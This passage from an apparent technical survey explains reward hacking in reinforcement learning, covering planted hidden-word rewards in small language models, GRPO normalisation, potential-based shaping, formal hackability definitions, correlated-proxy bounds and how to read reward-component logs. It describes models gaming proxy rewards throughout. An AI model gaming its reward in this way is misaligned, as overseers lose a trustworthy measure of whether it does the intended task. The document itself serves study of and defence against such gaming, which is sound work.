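The relation suggests that an auxiliary term can take over only if it varies between rollouts, since a constant has no covariance with anything, and only if the policy produces the rewarded behaviour at least occasionally. The takeover is also easier if the goal term has stopped varying, which happens when nearly every rollout succeeds or nearly every rollout fails.

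Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports experiments that vary these conditions one at a time. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts AI training, used Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, and trained it for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. In most runs the model had to write a short text that met a list of simple rules, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The reward was

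R = (1 − h)·visible + h·hidden

where the visible part scored the rules and the hidden part was 1 if the text contained a secret word, usually "silver". The prompt never asked for the word. A run could cost as little as 64 cents and take half an hour.

To test how common a behaviour has to be, Prime Intellect asked for a story about an ancient forest, without the list of rules, and rewarded a different word in each run.

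| Secret word | Outputs containing it before training | Steps until half the outputs contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Even "Tuesday", which has no natural place in a story about a forest, appeared in nearly half the outputs by the end. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows a takeover but doesn't prevent it.

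If a yes-or-no term occurs in a fraction p of outputs and is unrelated to the rest of the reward, the relation predicts that p grows at a rate of w·p·(1 − p). While p is small, it grows roughly exponentially, so each doubling of the starting frequency should save a fixed number of steps. For starting frequencies above about 1%, Prime Intellect found that each doubling saved three to five steps, as the relation predicts.

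Extrapolation from "forgotten" and "midnight" gives about 25 steps for "copper" and about 28 for "Tuesday", but these rarer words took much longer. One likely reason is that the formula describes an average over all possible outputs, while each update uses only the outputs in its batch. A word that occurs in 0.16% of outputs appears in a batch of 128 about once every five steps, so most early updates include no example of it. Ordinary gradient steps also push rare outputs only weakly, which may have added to the delay.

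The starting frequencies of the rare words are also uncertain. The percentages in the table match counts of 535, 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1 in 640 outputs, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story.

As "Tuesday" spread, the frequency of unrewarded words in the stories changed too. "Iron" became more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Prime Intellect attributes this to the model switching to a kind of adventure story in which a named weekday fits better. This agrees with the covariance relation, under which any measurable feature of an output becomes more common if it tends to accompany reward, whether or not the feature itself is rewarded.

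A prompt can also change how often the rewarded behaviour occurs at the start. When Prime Intellect told a 1B model not to write about metals or metallic colours, its use of "silver" began to rise sharply at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. Mentioning metals may have made the word more likely, and a model of that size may not follow "do not" reliably. The gap was smaller for a 3B model, at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it.

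### When the goal stops giving signal

Prime Intellect then changed the difficulty of the visible task while keeping the prompts and the hidden reward the same.

| How the visible rules counted | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the outputs contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Text must pass every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
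| Text must pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest where the visible reward was flat, and it had as much room to spread when no rollout could reach the goal as when every rollout did. In both cases all rollouts get the same visible reward, so subtracting the average removes it. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that an auxiliary term that has become constant drops out of the GRPO advantage, leaving only the goal term. By the same algebra, a constant goal term drops out and leaves only the auxiliary term.

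Prime Intellect attributes the ordering to competition for the little information each rollout gives the optimiser, where whatever the visible task doesn't use is available for learning the hidden word. In the plain covariance relation, the effects of different components add up, so they don't compete for a limited supply. If including "silver" neither helps nor hurts with the rules, its growth rate is h·Var(hidden), and all five settings should take the same time.

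GRPO's division by the standard deviation does create competition, because each component's rate becomes Cov(Cᵢ, R)/std(R). A visible reward that varies increases the denominator and slows the learning of the hidden word. If the visible reward doesn't vary, the division cancels the hidden word's weight, as in the earlier example where only format varied. Prime Intellect doesn't report whether its optimiser makes this division. Learning the rules and learning the word could also compete somewhat because they change the same parameters.

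Prime Intellect mentions no repeated runs, so some of the differences between settings may be noise. Three settings in the table give a rough idea of how much. Their visible reward was nearly flat, so they should have behaved almost identically, yet they took 38, 47 and 51 steps. Given that spread, 77 steps looks like a real delay, but 58 could easily be chance. The experiments also used a very small model and a term planted to see whether the model would find it. They are good evidence that a takeover can happen this way, but weaker evidence about how often it happens in large training runs, where the auxiliary terms usually have some connection to the task.

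Prime Intellect tried to block "silver" by adding a visible rule that no word could contain the letter "v". The rule should have given "silver" a negative covariance with the visible reward and slowed its adoption. But many English words contain a "v", so the rule also limited how high the visible reward could go. The visible reward levelled off, and the model adopted "silver" more readily than before. Adding "silver" doesn't lower the visible reward of a text that already breaks the rule with "very" or "over", so the rule discourages the word only in texts that would otherwise have passed.

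Prime Intellect also tracked how much the hidden reward varied within each group of rollouts. The share of outputs containing "silver" stayed near zero at first, rose to about half over roughly 20 steps, and then to nearly all. In every run where the word took over, the variance peaked within two steps of takeoff, when 34% to 58% of outputs contained the word.

This coincidence mostly follows from the definitions. Takeoff here means that the word appears in more than 50% of outputs and stays above that level, and p·(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%. The peak is therefore a poor warning, because about half the outputs already contain the word by then. The earlier rise in variance would be more useful to someone who already knew which term to watch.

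### When the easier reward does not win

An easier reward doesn't always keep a model from learning the harder one. In a small experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 100 grade-school maths problems under three rewards: one for putting the answer in the requested tags, one for correctness, and a combination weighted 0.3 for format and 0.7 for correctness. A separate accuracy measure took the last number in each response as the answer.

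| Reward | Correct format, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Correctness only | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| Both | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

Each reward on its own damaged the behaviour it left out. Format was also much easier to learn, reaching 97% within 20 steps when it was the only reward. The experimenter therefore expected format to dominate the combined run, but both measures improved, and accuracy ended up almost as high as with the correctness reward alone. (Accuracy did dip to 22.3% at step 20 before recovering.)

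The covariance relation explains this quite well. The two single-reward runs suggest a negative covariance between format and correctness, since rewarding either one lowered the other. In the combined run, an answer that the reward counted as correct earned at least 0.7 and any other answer earned at most 0.3. Every correct answer scored above every incorrect one, so a negative covariance with format couldn't make correctness fall. In the worked example, by contrast, a wrong answer could earn 2 points while a correct one could earn only 1.

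Each reward had a single run, evaluated on 50 problems, and the format-only run used different hardware. The drop from 22.8% to 2.5% is too large and steady to be noise. The gains in accuracy are small enough that a repeat might give different results.

He et al. report a case in which the model learned the goal term first. In their tool-calling runs, the correctness score rose sharply and levelled off around steps 25 to 30, while the format score stayed near zero until afterwards, when it also rose sharply. The correctness score had six times the range of the format score, so its variance could be up to 36 times as large. A model can therefore learn an auxiliary term more slowly than the goal term, even when the auxiliary term looks simple to a person.

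*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports the opposite outcome for an agent that searches for medical information. Format made up only a small part of the reward, yet the format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning always exploits the weakest signal in the reward, but "always" is too strong given the results on maths and tool calling.

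A larger weight on correctness isn't enough to prevent a takeover either. Li and colleagues repeated their brevity experiment with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, so that every correct answer again outscored every incorrect one. Qwen3-1.7B still ended up solving only 20.2% of problems within four tries, compared with 48.1% without the brevity reward.

The paper's explanation starts with questions the model can't solve. On these, only the brevity reward varies, and GRPO cancels that reward's small weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This must have happened often early in training, since the untrained model solved just 14% of problems within four tries. Because the same network answers every question, a habit of short guesses learned on hard questions can spread to questions the model would otherwise have got right. The covariance relation doesn't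 capture this spread because it treats each question separately.

However, a high share of unsolved questions doesn't by itself determine whether an auxiliary term takes over. The larger Qwen3-4B solved even fewer problems before training, 7.6% within four tries. After training on correctness alone, it solved 63.4%. With a brevity reward added at the same 0.9 and 0.1 weights, it solved 21.3%, but with a reward for negative answers instead, it solved 61.6%. On the 1.7B model, the same reward for negative answers took over, raising their share from 0.7% to 99.9%, and the model solved 4.0% of problems.

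## Which auxiliary terms cannot mislead

An auxiliary term that adds the same total reward to every rollout can't dominate learning, but it can still help. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to build a term whose values vary from step to step, which can guide learning, but add up to the same amount over every rollout from a given starting point.

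### Potential-based shaping

The designers first give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. (A state is the situation the policy faces at one step, such as a vehicle's position or, for a language model, the question and the text so far.) The potential is usually a guess at how close the state is to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

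F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting (γ = 1), the bonuses over three steps are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain. With discounting, the bonus t steps into the rollout counts γᵗ times as much. The middle terms still cancel, and the sum after T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever a rollout can end, this leaves

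shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The policy has no influence on where it starts, so the bonus shifts every policy's average return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The bonus also preserves the ranking of actions in any state s, because it lowers the long-run value of each action by Φ(s).

*HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on training the software that controls a language-model agent, proves the identity for average returns, so a 5-point rise in the shaped return on a training curve is a 5-point rise in the original return. This holds for every policy, including the mediocre ones in the middle of training, as long as the mix of starting points stays the same. The identity doesn't show that the goal term rewards the intended behavior, so the shaped return can also rise because the policy is gaming that term.

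Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus on moves between states can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. Such a bonus is therefore safe only if the designers know something about the environment that rules this out.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

A bonus for progress can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on part of each circle and lost none on the rest.

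Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, reduces the problem to four positions in a row with the goal beyond the last. Each move costs 1 point, except that the final move into the goal pays 100. The plain bonus adds 3 points to every other forward move. The potential-based bonus comes from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, without discounting, so a forward move gains 3 points and a backward move loses 3. The smallest loop is one move forward and one back:

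- no bonus: −1 − 1 = −2
- plain bonus: (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1
- potential-based bonus: (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2

The table gives the totals for two complete rides from the first position.

| Ride | No bonus | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 20 loops, then the goal | 57 | 126 | 66 |

If training moves the policy from the first ride to the second, the total under the plain bonus rises from 106 to 126 while the original reward falls from 97 to 57. Looping forever would score even higher under this bonus. Under the potential-based bonus, both totals are 9 points above the original reward, so the total falls by the same 40 points as the original reward does.

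When the discount factor γ is below 1, a loop can earn some bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a loop can earn positive bonuses. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 0.99. An agent that stands still 10 metres away earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step. Over an endless rollout, the discounted total is 10 points, the same as for riding straight to the goal, so standing still has no advantage. But many training dashboards plot the undiscounted sum of rewards, where a thousand steps of standing still earn 100 points and a direct ride of ten steps earns about 10.5. The guarantee covers only the return computed with the same discount factor as the bonus, a condition that *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states explicitly.

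Shaping can also mislead at the end of a rollout. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, so the potential added by the last step is never subtracted. Suppose a time limit stops Klassen's bicycle before it reaches the goal. The bicycle keeps 9 points if it stops beside the goal but none if it stops where it began, although it failed both times. Designers can prevent this by setting the potential to the same value, normally zero, at the end of every rollout, including those stopped by a time limit.

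### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem covers how finished policies rank, but not how training reaches them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common learning methods, the bonus has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each state is. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at those values, and Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. The learner has to correct a bad guess, and if training stops before it has done so, the policy can be worse than one trained without the bonus, even though the best policy is the same in both cases.

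Sources differ on potentials that change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential throughout training and cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds. *Length Value Model* (2026) says that the guarantee no longer applies directly when the potential changes along with the policy. The shaping terms still cancel if each step subtracts exactly the number that the previous step added, for example because the potential changes only between rollouts. However, the constant left over can change. If a learned potential lowers its estimate for the starting state from 5 to 2, the shaped return rises by 3 points with no change in the policy. Early and late points on the curve can therefore fail to be comparable even if the guarantee holds for the best policy throughout training.

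Language-model training often uses rewards of this form without the theorem's guarantee. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, rewards the change in a potential from one state to the next, but applies this reward to whole responses with GRPO's normalisation. The paper therefore calls the theorem an argument for the method's soundness and doesn't claim that the guarantee still holds. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) likewise uses potentials only as a model of what a good step-by-step reward looks like.

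Exact shaping has no effect in the usual form of GRPO. All responses in a group start from the same question, so the bonuses add the same constant to each response's total reward and drop out of the advantage. They can have an effect only if the optimiser uses them step by step.

The more serious limitation is that a potential-based term doesn't change how policies rank, while designers often add format, cost and safety terms because they want the policy to behave differently. A potential built from a response's expected remaining length, as in *Length Value Model*, can only help the policy learn sooner which choices lead to a good final score. It doesn't reward a response for being short.

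People also use ordinary bonuses because they can work very well. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had language models write bonuses for small grid-world tasks. In one task, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate was 2.3% without bonuses and 97.6% after the model revised its bonuses in response to short trial runs. In another task, crossing a gap in a lava field, the model's first bonuses cut the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%, though results varied a lot between runs.

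None of these bonuses had the potential-based form. Wang and colleagues note that a one-time bonus, such as 0.2 points for picking up the key, can't accumulate, but it can still change which rollouts score best. A bonus at every step is riskier because it can favour longer rollouts. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a compromise in which ordinary bonuses shrink to zero by the end of training. At that point only the original reward is left to optimise, but until then the shrinking bonuses also change the total reward.

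### Unhackable proxies

Potential-based shaping compares a total with the original reward, and the original reward may itself be a poor measure of what the designers want. A rising proxy would be safe to trust if it could never go with a fall in the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. Two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

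J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two reward functions. If there is no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may rise while the true reward stays the same.

The main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. The table compares this true reward with two simpler proxies, one that gives points for the attic and the bedroom and one that gives points only for the attic.

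| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Attic and bedroom proxy | Attic-only proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 and the true reward falls from 2 to 1. The proxy that rewards cleaning two rooms is unhackable, because no switch that raises it lowers the true reward. Leaving out one room is safe here because that room is worth no more than either of the others.

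Rounding can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the same proxy scores the attic and bedroom together (2.5 true points) above the kitchen alone (3 true points).

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the two-room proxy becomes hackable too. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, the proxy reward rises to 0.5 and the true reward falls to 0.5.

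The general reason is that average return is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. It is the sum of those frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. In the robot's case, the true reward is the sum of three cleaning probabilities and the proxy is the sum of the first two. Raising the attic's probability by one percentage point and lowering the kitchen's by two raises the proxy by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.01. For any two linear functions, some change raises one and lowers the other, unless they increase in exactly the same direction or one of them is constant. A policy that can shift its probabilities freely can make that change.

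Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same score. The result still holds within the set of nearly optimal policies and within the set of nearly deterministic ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves it again by comparing the gradients of the two returns. Unless these gradients always point the same way, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other.

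A correctly built potential-based term passes this test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Almost any other auxiliary term fails it, including every format or cost term that works as its designers intended. Certifying that the total reward is rising for intended reasons therefore requires knowing something about the policies that training produces, as well as the reward formula.

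With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small missing condition to this theorem.) Someone choosing between ten saved versions of a model has a finite set, but the theorem shows only that some useful unhackable proxy exists, and the one they are using may not be unhackable.

### Whether the standard is too strict

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It treats a reward as hackable if the two rewards rank any pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find those policies. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because solving climate change would score badly on it, though nobody expects the robot to find that policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability also doesn't show that the trained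 policy will perform badly.

A less demanding approach is to limit how far the two rewards can differ. In the made-up reward that pays 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correct format, format can never add more than 0.2 to the average total, so any rise of more than 0.2 must include more correct answers. If 40% of answers are already well formatted at the start, format has only 0.12 left to add. The total in that example rose by 0.15, so at least 0.03 of the rise had to come from correctness. (The actual figure was 0.05.)

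This works for auxiliary terms because the designers choose their size. It shows only that the goal term rose, not that it rose as far as it would have without the auxiliary term. It also does little to guard against a flawed goal term, since a checker can give the maximum score to a worthless answer.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization pressure on a proxy increases, if a single parameter sets that pressure. So if the true reward has risen and then begun to fall, more pressure won't make it rise again. Full training runs change a policy in many ways at once, so the result is at most a rough guide to them.

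### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective in behaviour they have seen or imagined. Their example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help keep traffic moving. The true objective is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two go together in ordinary driving. When optimised for average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited.

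Their definition therefore starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. The reference policy's true reward provides a threshold that Skalse and colleagues' definition lacks, and the correlation requirement excludes proxies that never tracked the objective.

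Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a bound on the loss. Let g be the proxy's gain over the reference policy, in units of the proxy's standard deviation under that policy. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

(g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has departed from the reference policy. For each state and action, we take the ratio of how often the new policy visits it to how often the reference policy did. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does things the reference policy rarely did.

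The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. The remainder has variance 1 − r², so a policy whose chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is χ² can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by working out the worst true reward that is compatible with the correlation. The gain is then at least

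r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²)

The next table applies both bounds to an invented training run with r = 0.8.

| Point in training | Proxy gain g | χ² | True gain is at least (Laidlaw et al.) | True gain is at least (Liu, Sun and Zheng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9 | 1 | +0.38 | +0.46 |
| Middle | 1.3 | 4 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Late | 1.5 | 9 | −0.38 | −0.36 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the guaranteed gain shrinks and then disappears. The true reward may still be rising late in training, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

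Both bounds reach zero when g equals √(1 − r²)·√χ², so although the newer one can guarantee a larger gain, it never certifies a run that the older one doesn't. Since g can't exceed √χ², certification requires the proxy to gain at least 60% of the maximum possible at that χ² when r = 0.8, and at least 92% when r = 0.4.

Large changes in behaviour make this condition hard to satisfy. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the share of stories containing "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7%. That change alone makes χ² at least 141, so even with r = 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by more than seven standard deviations for the bound to guarantee anything.

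Laidlaw and colleagues also turn the bound into a training method that subtracts a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy. They compared it with the usual penalty in language-model training, a KL penalty, which limits how much the policy's choices change in each state. The table shows the median true reward over five runs with the best penalty strength for each method. (Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.)

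| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

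Without a penalty, optimizing the proxy did worse than the reference policy on every task. The χ² penalty prevented this each time. On insulin dosing it did much better than the KL penalty, because small changes to each dose can add up to very different blood sugar levels. On the pandemic task it prevented the loss but achieved little of the possible improvement. These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strengths using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that this is impossible when the true reward is unknown.

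Using the bound on a real run requires knowing r, which means scoring a sample of the reference policy's behaviour with a trustworthy held-out measure. Liu, Sun and Zheng say there is no principled way to choose r when this isn't possible. They searched over several values and chose ones from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing. The bound also requires the new policy to do only things the reference policy sometimes did, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad any other behaviour might be.

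Researchers also have to estimate χ², usually by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the earlier method trained this network too little, so policies still reached states the reference policy had never visited. Longer training reduced the problem. On the pandemic and insulin tasks, their network detected no unvisited states, but they suggest that it may have missed rare events. An exploit that was rare before training should make χ² large, so a network that misses it makes the guarantee look stronger than it is.

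## Splitting a rise in the total by component

The bounds based on r and χ² depend on quantities that are hard to estimate. A simpler check is to save the component values that the training code already computes and work out how much each component contributed to a rise in the total.

Because the average total is the weighted sum of the average components, the change between two points in training, with fixed weights, is

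change in mean(R) = w₁·(change in mean(C₁)) + … + wₙ·(change in mean(Cₙ))

The split is exact for the measured rollouts, even if the components are correlated. Suppose a reward has weights of 1 for success, 0.5 for progress and 0.3 for style.

| Component | Weight | Early average | Late average | Contribution to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Progress | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
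| Style | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| Total | | 0.55 | 0.87 | +0.32 |

The total rose by more than half while the agent got slightly worse at the task. If success had stayed at 0.20, the total would have risen more, by 0.37, so none of the rise came from doing the task better.

The fall in success might be due to chance. With 100 rollouts at each point, a difference of 0.05 is about one standard error, and with 1,000 it is about three. Even if success didn't really fall, the other two terms account for the whole rise.

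Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider (2020), in *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL*, proposed plotting each component over a single rollout, next to the agent's states and actions. A designer could then see what the agent was doing when it earned reward from a particular component. They suggest this would help people design rewards that resist hacking, but their worked example is about errors in the agent's value estimates.

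### Where component logs mislead

The first thing to check is whether the log contains raw or weighted values. In the example, the raw averages for progress and style rose by similar amounts (0.50 and 0.40), but progress contributed twice as much as style to the rise in the total. Mistaking the raw values for contributions would also give a total rise of 0.85 instead of 0.32.

Logged terms can fail to add up to the total even when they include the weights. The training code in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide for people who train legged robots, multiplies each term by its weight before logging it. An optional setting then replaces any negative total for a step with zero but doesn't change the logged terms. If a step earns 0.2 for following a command and loses 0.6 in penalties, the logged terms add up to −0.4, but the optimiser receives 0. If the penalties later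 shrink to 0.3, the logged sum rises to −0.1 and the optimiser still receives 0. Plotting the total minus the sum of the weighted terms is a simple safeguard, because the difference should always be zero.

If a weight changes during training, the split needs an extra part for each component:

change in w·C = (average w)·(change in C) + (average C)·(change in w)

where each average is the midpoint of the early and late values. Suppose the designers raise the weight on style from 0.3 to 0.5 during the example run. Style's contribution to the rise is then 0.30 instead of 0.12. Of this, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 comes from the policy's behaviour and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 from the new weight.

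An average can also hide a few extreme rollouts. If the progress component has no upper limit, its average can rise from 0.40 to 0.90 because one rollout in 100 earns 50.4 by repeating a loop, while the other 99 still earn 0.40. The split correctly attributes 0.25 of the rise in the total to progress, but it doesn't show that this increase came from one rollout. The highest values and a few percentiles would reveal the loop. The same split also works on a single rollout.

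Longer episodes cause a similar problem when the agent earns a bonus at every step. At 0.01 points per step, the progress term rises from 0.40 to 0.90 if episodes grow from 40 steps to 90, even though the agent earns no more per step. A robot-training library published by mujocolab divides each term's total for an episode by the episode's duration before logging it. This makes runs with different episode lengths comparable, but in the example the logged value would stay flat while the return rose. Dividing by a fixed maximum length instead would leave the growth visible. Logging the episode length as well solves the problem.

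*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) accounts for the length of attempts when testing reward functions written by a language model. Many of its tasks end as soon as the agent succeeds, so failed attempts last longer and can collect more total reward. The framework therefore checks whether successful attempts earn more reward per step than failed ones, and skips training on reward functions that do badly on this check.

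A check that compares reward per step can pass a bad reward, because the optimiser maximises the total. Ignoring discounting, a successful episode that earns 1 point per step for 20 steps gets 20 points, while a failed one that earns 0.5 per step for 100 steps gets 50. The check passes because the success earns more per step, but the optimiser will favour the failure.

Penalties need care because a shrinking penalty raises the total reward. If a robot's penalty for using power goes from −0.30 to −0.05, it contributes +0.25 to the rise, the same as progress does in the example. The robot may have learned to move efficiently, or it may have stopped moving. Dividing the power used by the distance covered would distinguish the two. For a search agent like Verma's, a similar check would be to count tool calls per solved question.

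### The KL penalty

The drift penalty in language-model training, which PPO usually includes in the total and GRPO applies separately, is a component too. Under PPO, the total for a response o is

R = score − β·[log π(o) − log π_start(o)]

where π(o) is the probability that the current policy gives the response and π_start(o) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The average of the bracket over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart, and β is its weight.

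Suppose the score rises from 1.0 to 2.0 while the divergence grows from 0 to 8, with β at 0.05. The total rises by only 0.6, because the penalty grows by 0.4. If the score then rises from 2.0 to 2.2 while the divergence grows from 8 to 12, the gain and the added penalty cancel and the total stays flat. Someone watching only the total would think that training had stalled, although the policy is still changing and its divergence is growing more for each point of score gained.

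The log should therefore record the penalty separately. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a widely used training library, lists separate entries for the score, the divergence, the penalty (β times the divergence) and the total after the penalty. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, an early description of the same library, describes adjusting β automatically during training to bring the divergence to a chosen target. If the divergence is 8 and β drops from 0.05 to 0.02, the total rises by 0.24 even if the policy doesn't change. A comparison between a GRPO run and a PPO run should therefore use their scores, not their totals.

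### Eureka and its successors

Component logs can also guide changes to the reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward programs for simulated robots. Each program had to return its components as well as the total. In each of a run's five rounds, GPT-4 wrote 16 programs. The system trained a policy on each program that ran, then picked the best program using a separate measure of task success. Before writing the next 16, GPT-4 received the best program's component values, sampled at regular points in training, along with their maximum, mean and minimum.

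The prompt gave GPT-4 three rules for reading the values:

- If success stays near zero, rewrite the whole reward.
- If a component barely changes, rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
- If a component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

The resulting rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. When GPT-4 received only the task score, without the component values, the average normalised score on a set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%. This is good evidence that component logs help a designer find rewards that train well, but the rules are little help in telling whether a rise was intended, because they never check whether an auxiliary term moves in the same direction as success. In the example at the start of this section, success isn't near zero and every component changes, so only the rule about size could apply.

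The second rule can also give the wrong result. A component may stay flat because the policy satisfied it from the start, and dropping it removes the incentive that would restore the behaviour if another component weakened it.

One of the reward programs that Ma and colleagues print, for a robot hand that turns an object, contains two of the traps above. Its total is 0.5 times a rotation term plus 0.3 times a distance term minus 0.2 times a penalty for spinning, but it returns the three components without their weights and the penalty without its minus sign. GPT-4 also had the code, so it could apply the weights and the sign, but a person with only the plots could not.

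The penalty is also odd because, above a speed of 0.5, it shrinks as the object spins faster. It is zero up to that speed and then equals exp(−5·(speed − 0.5)), which falls from close to 1 just above the threshold to below 0.01 at a speed of 1.5. A falling penalty could therefore mean that the hand had slowed the object down or was spinning it much faster.

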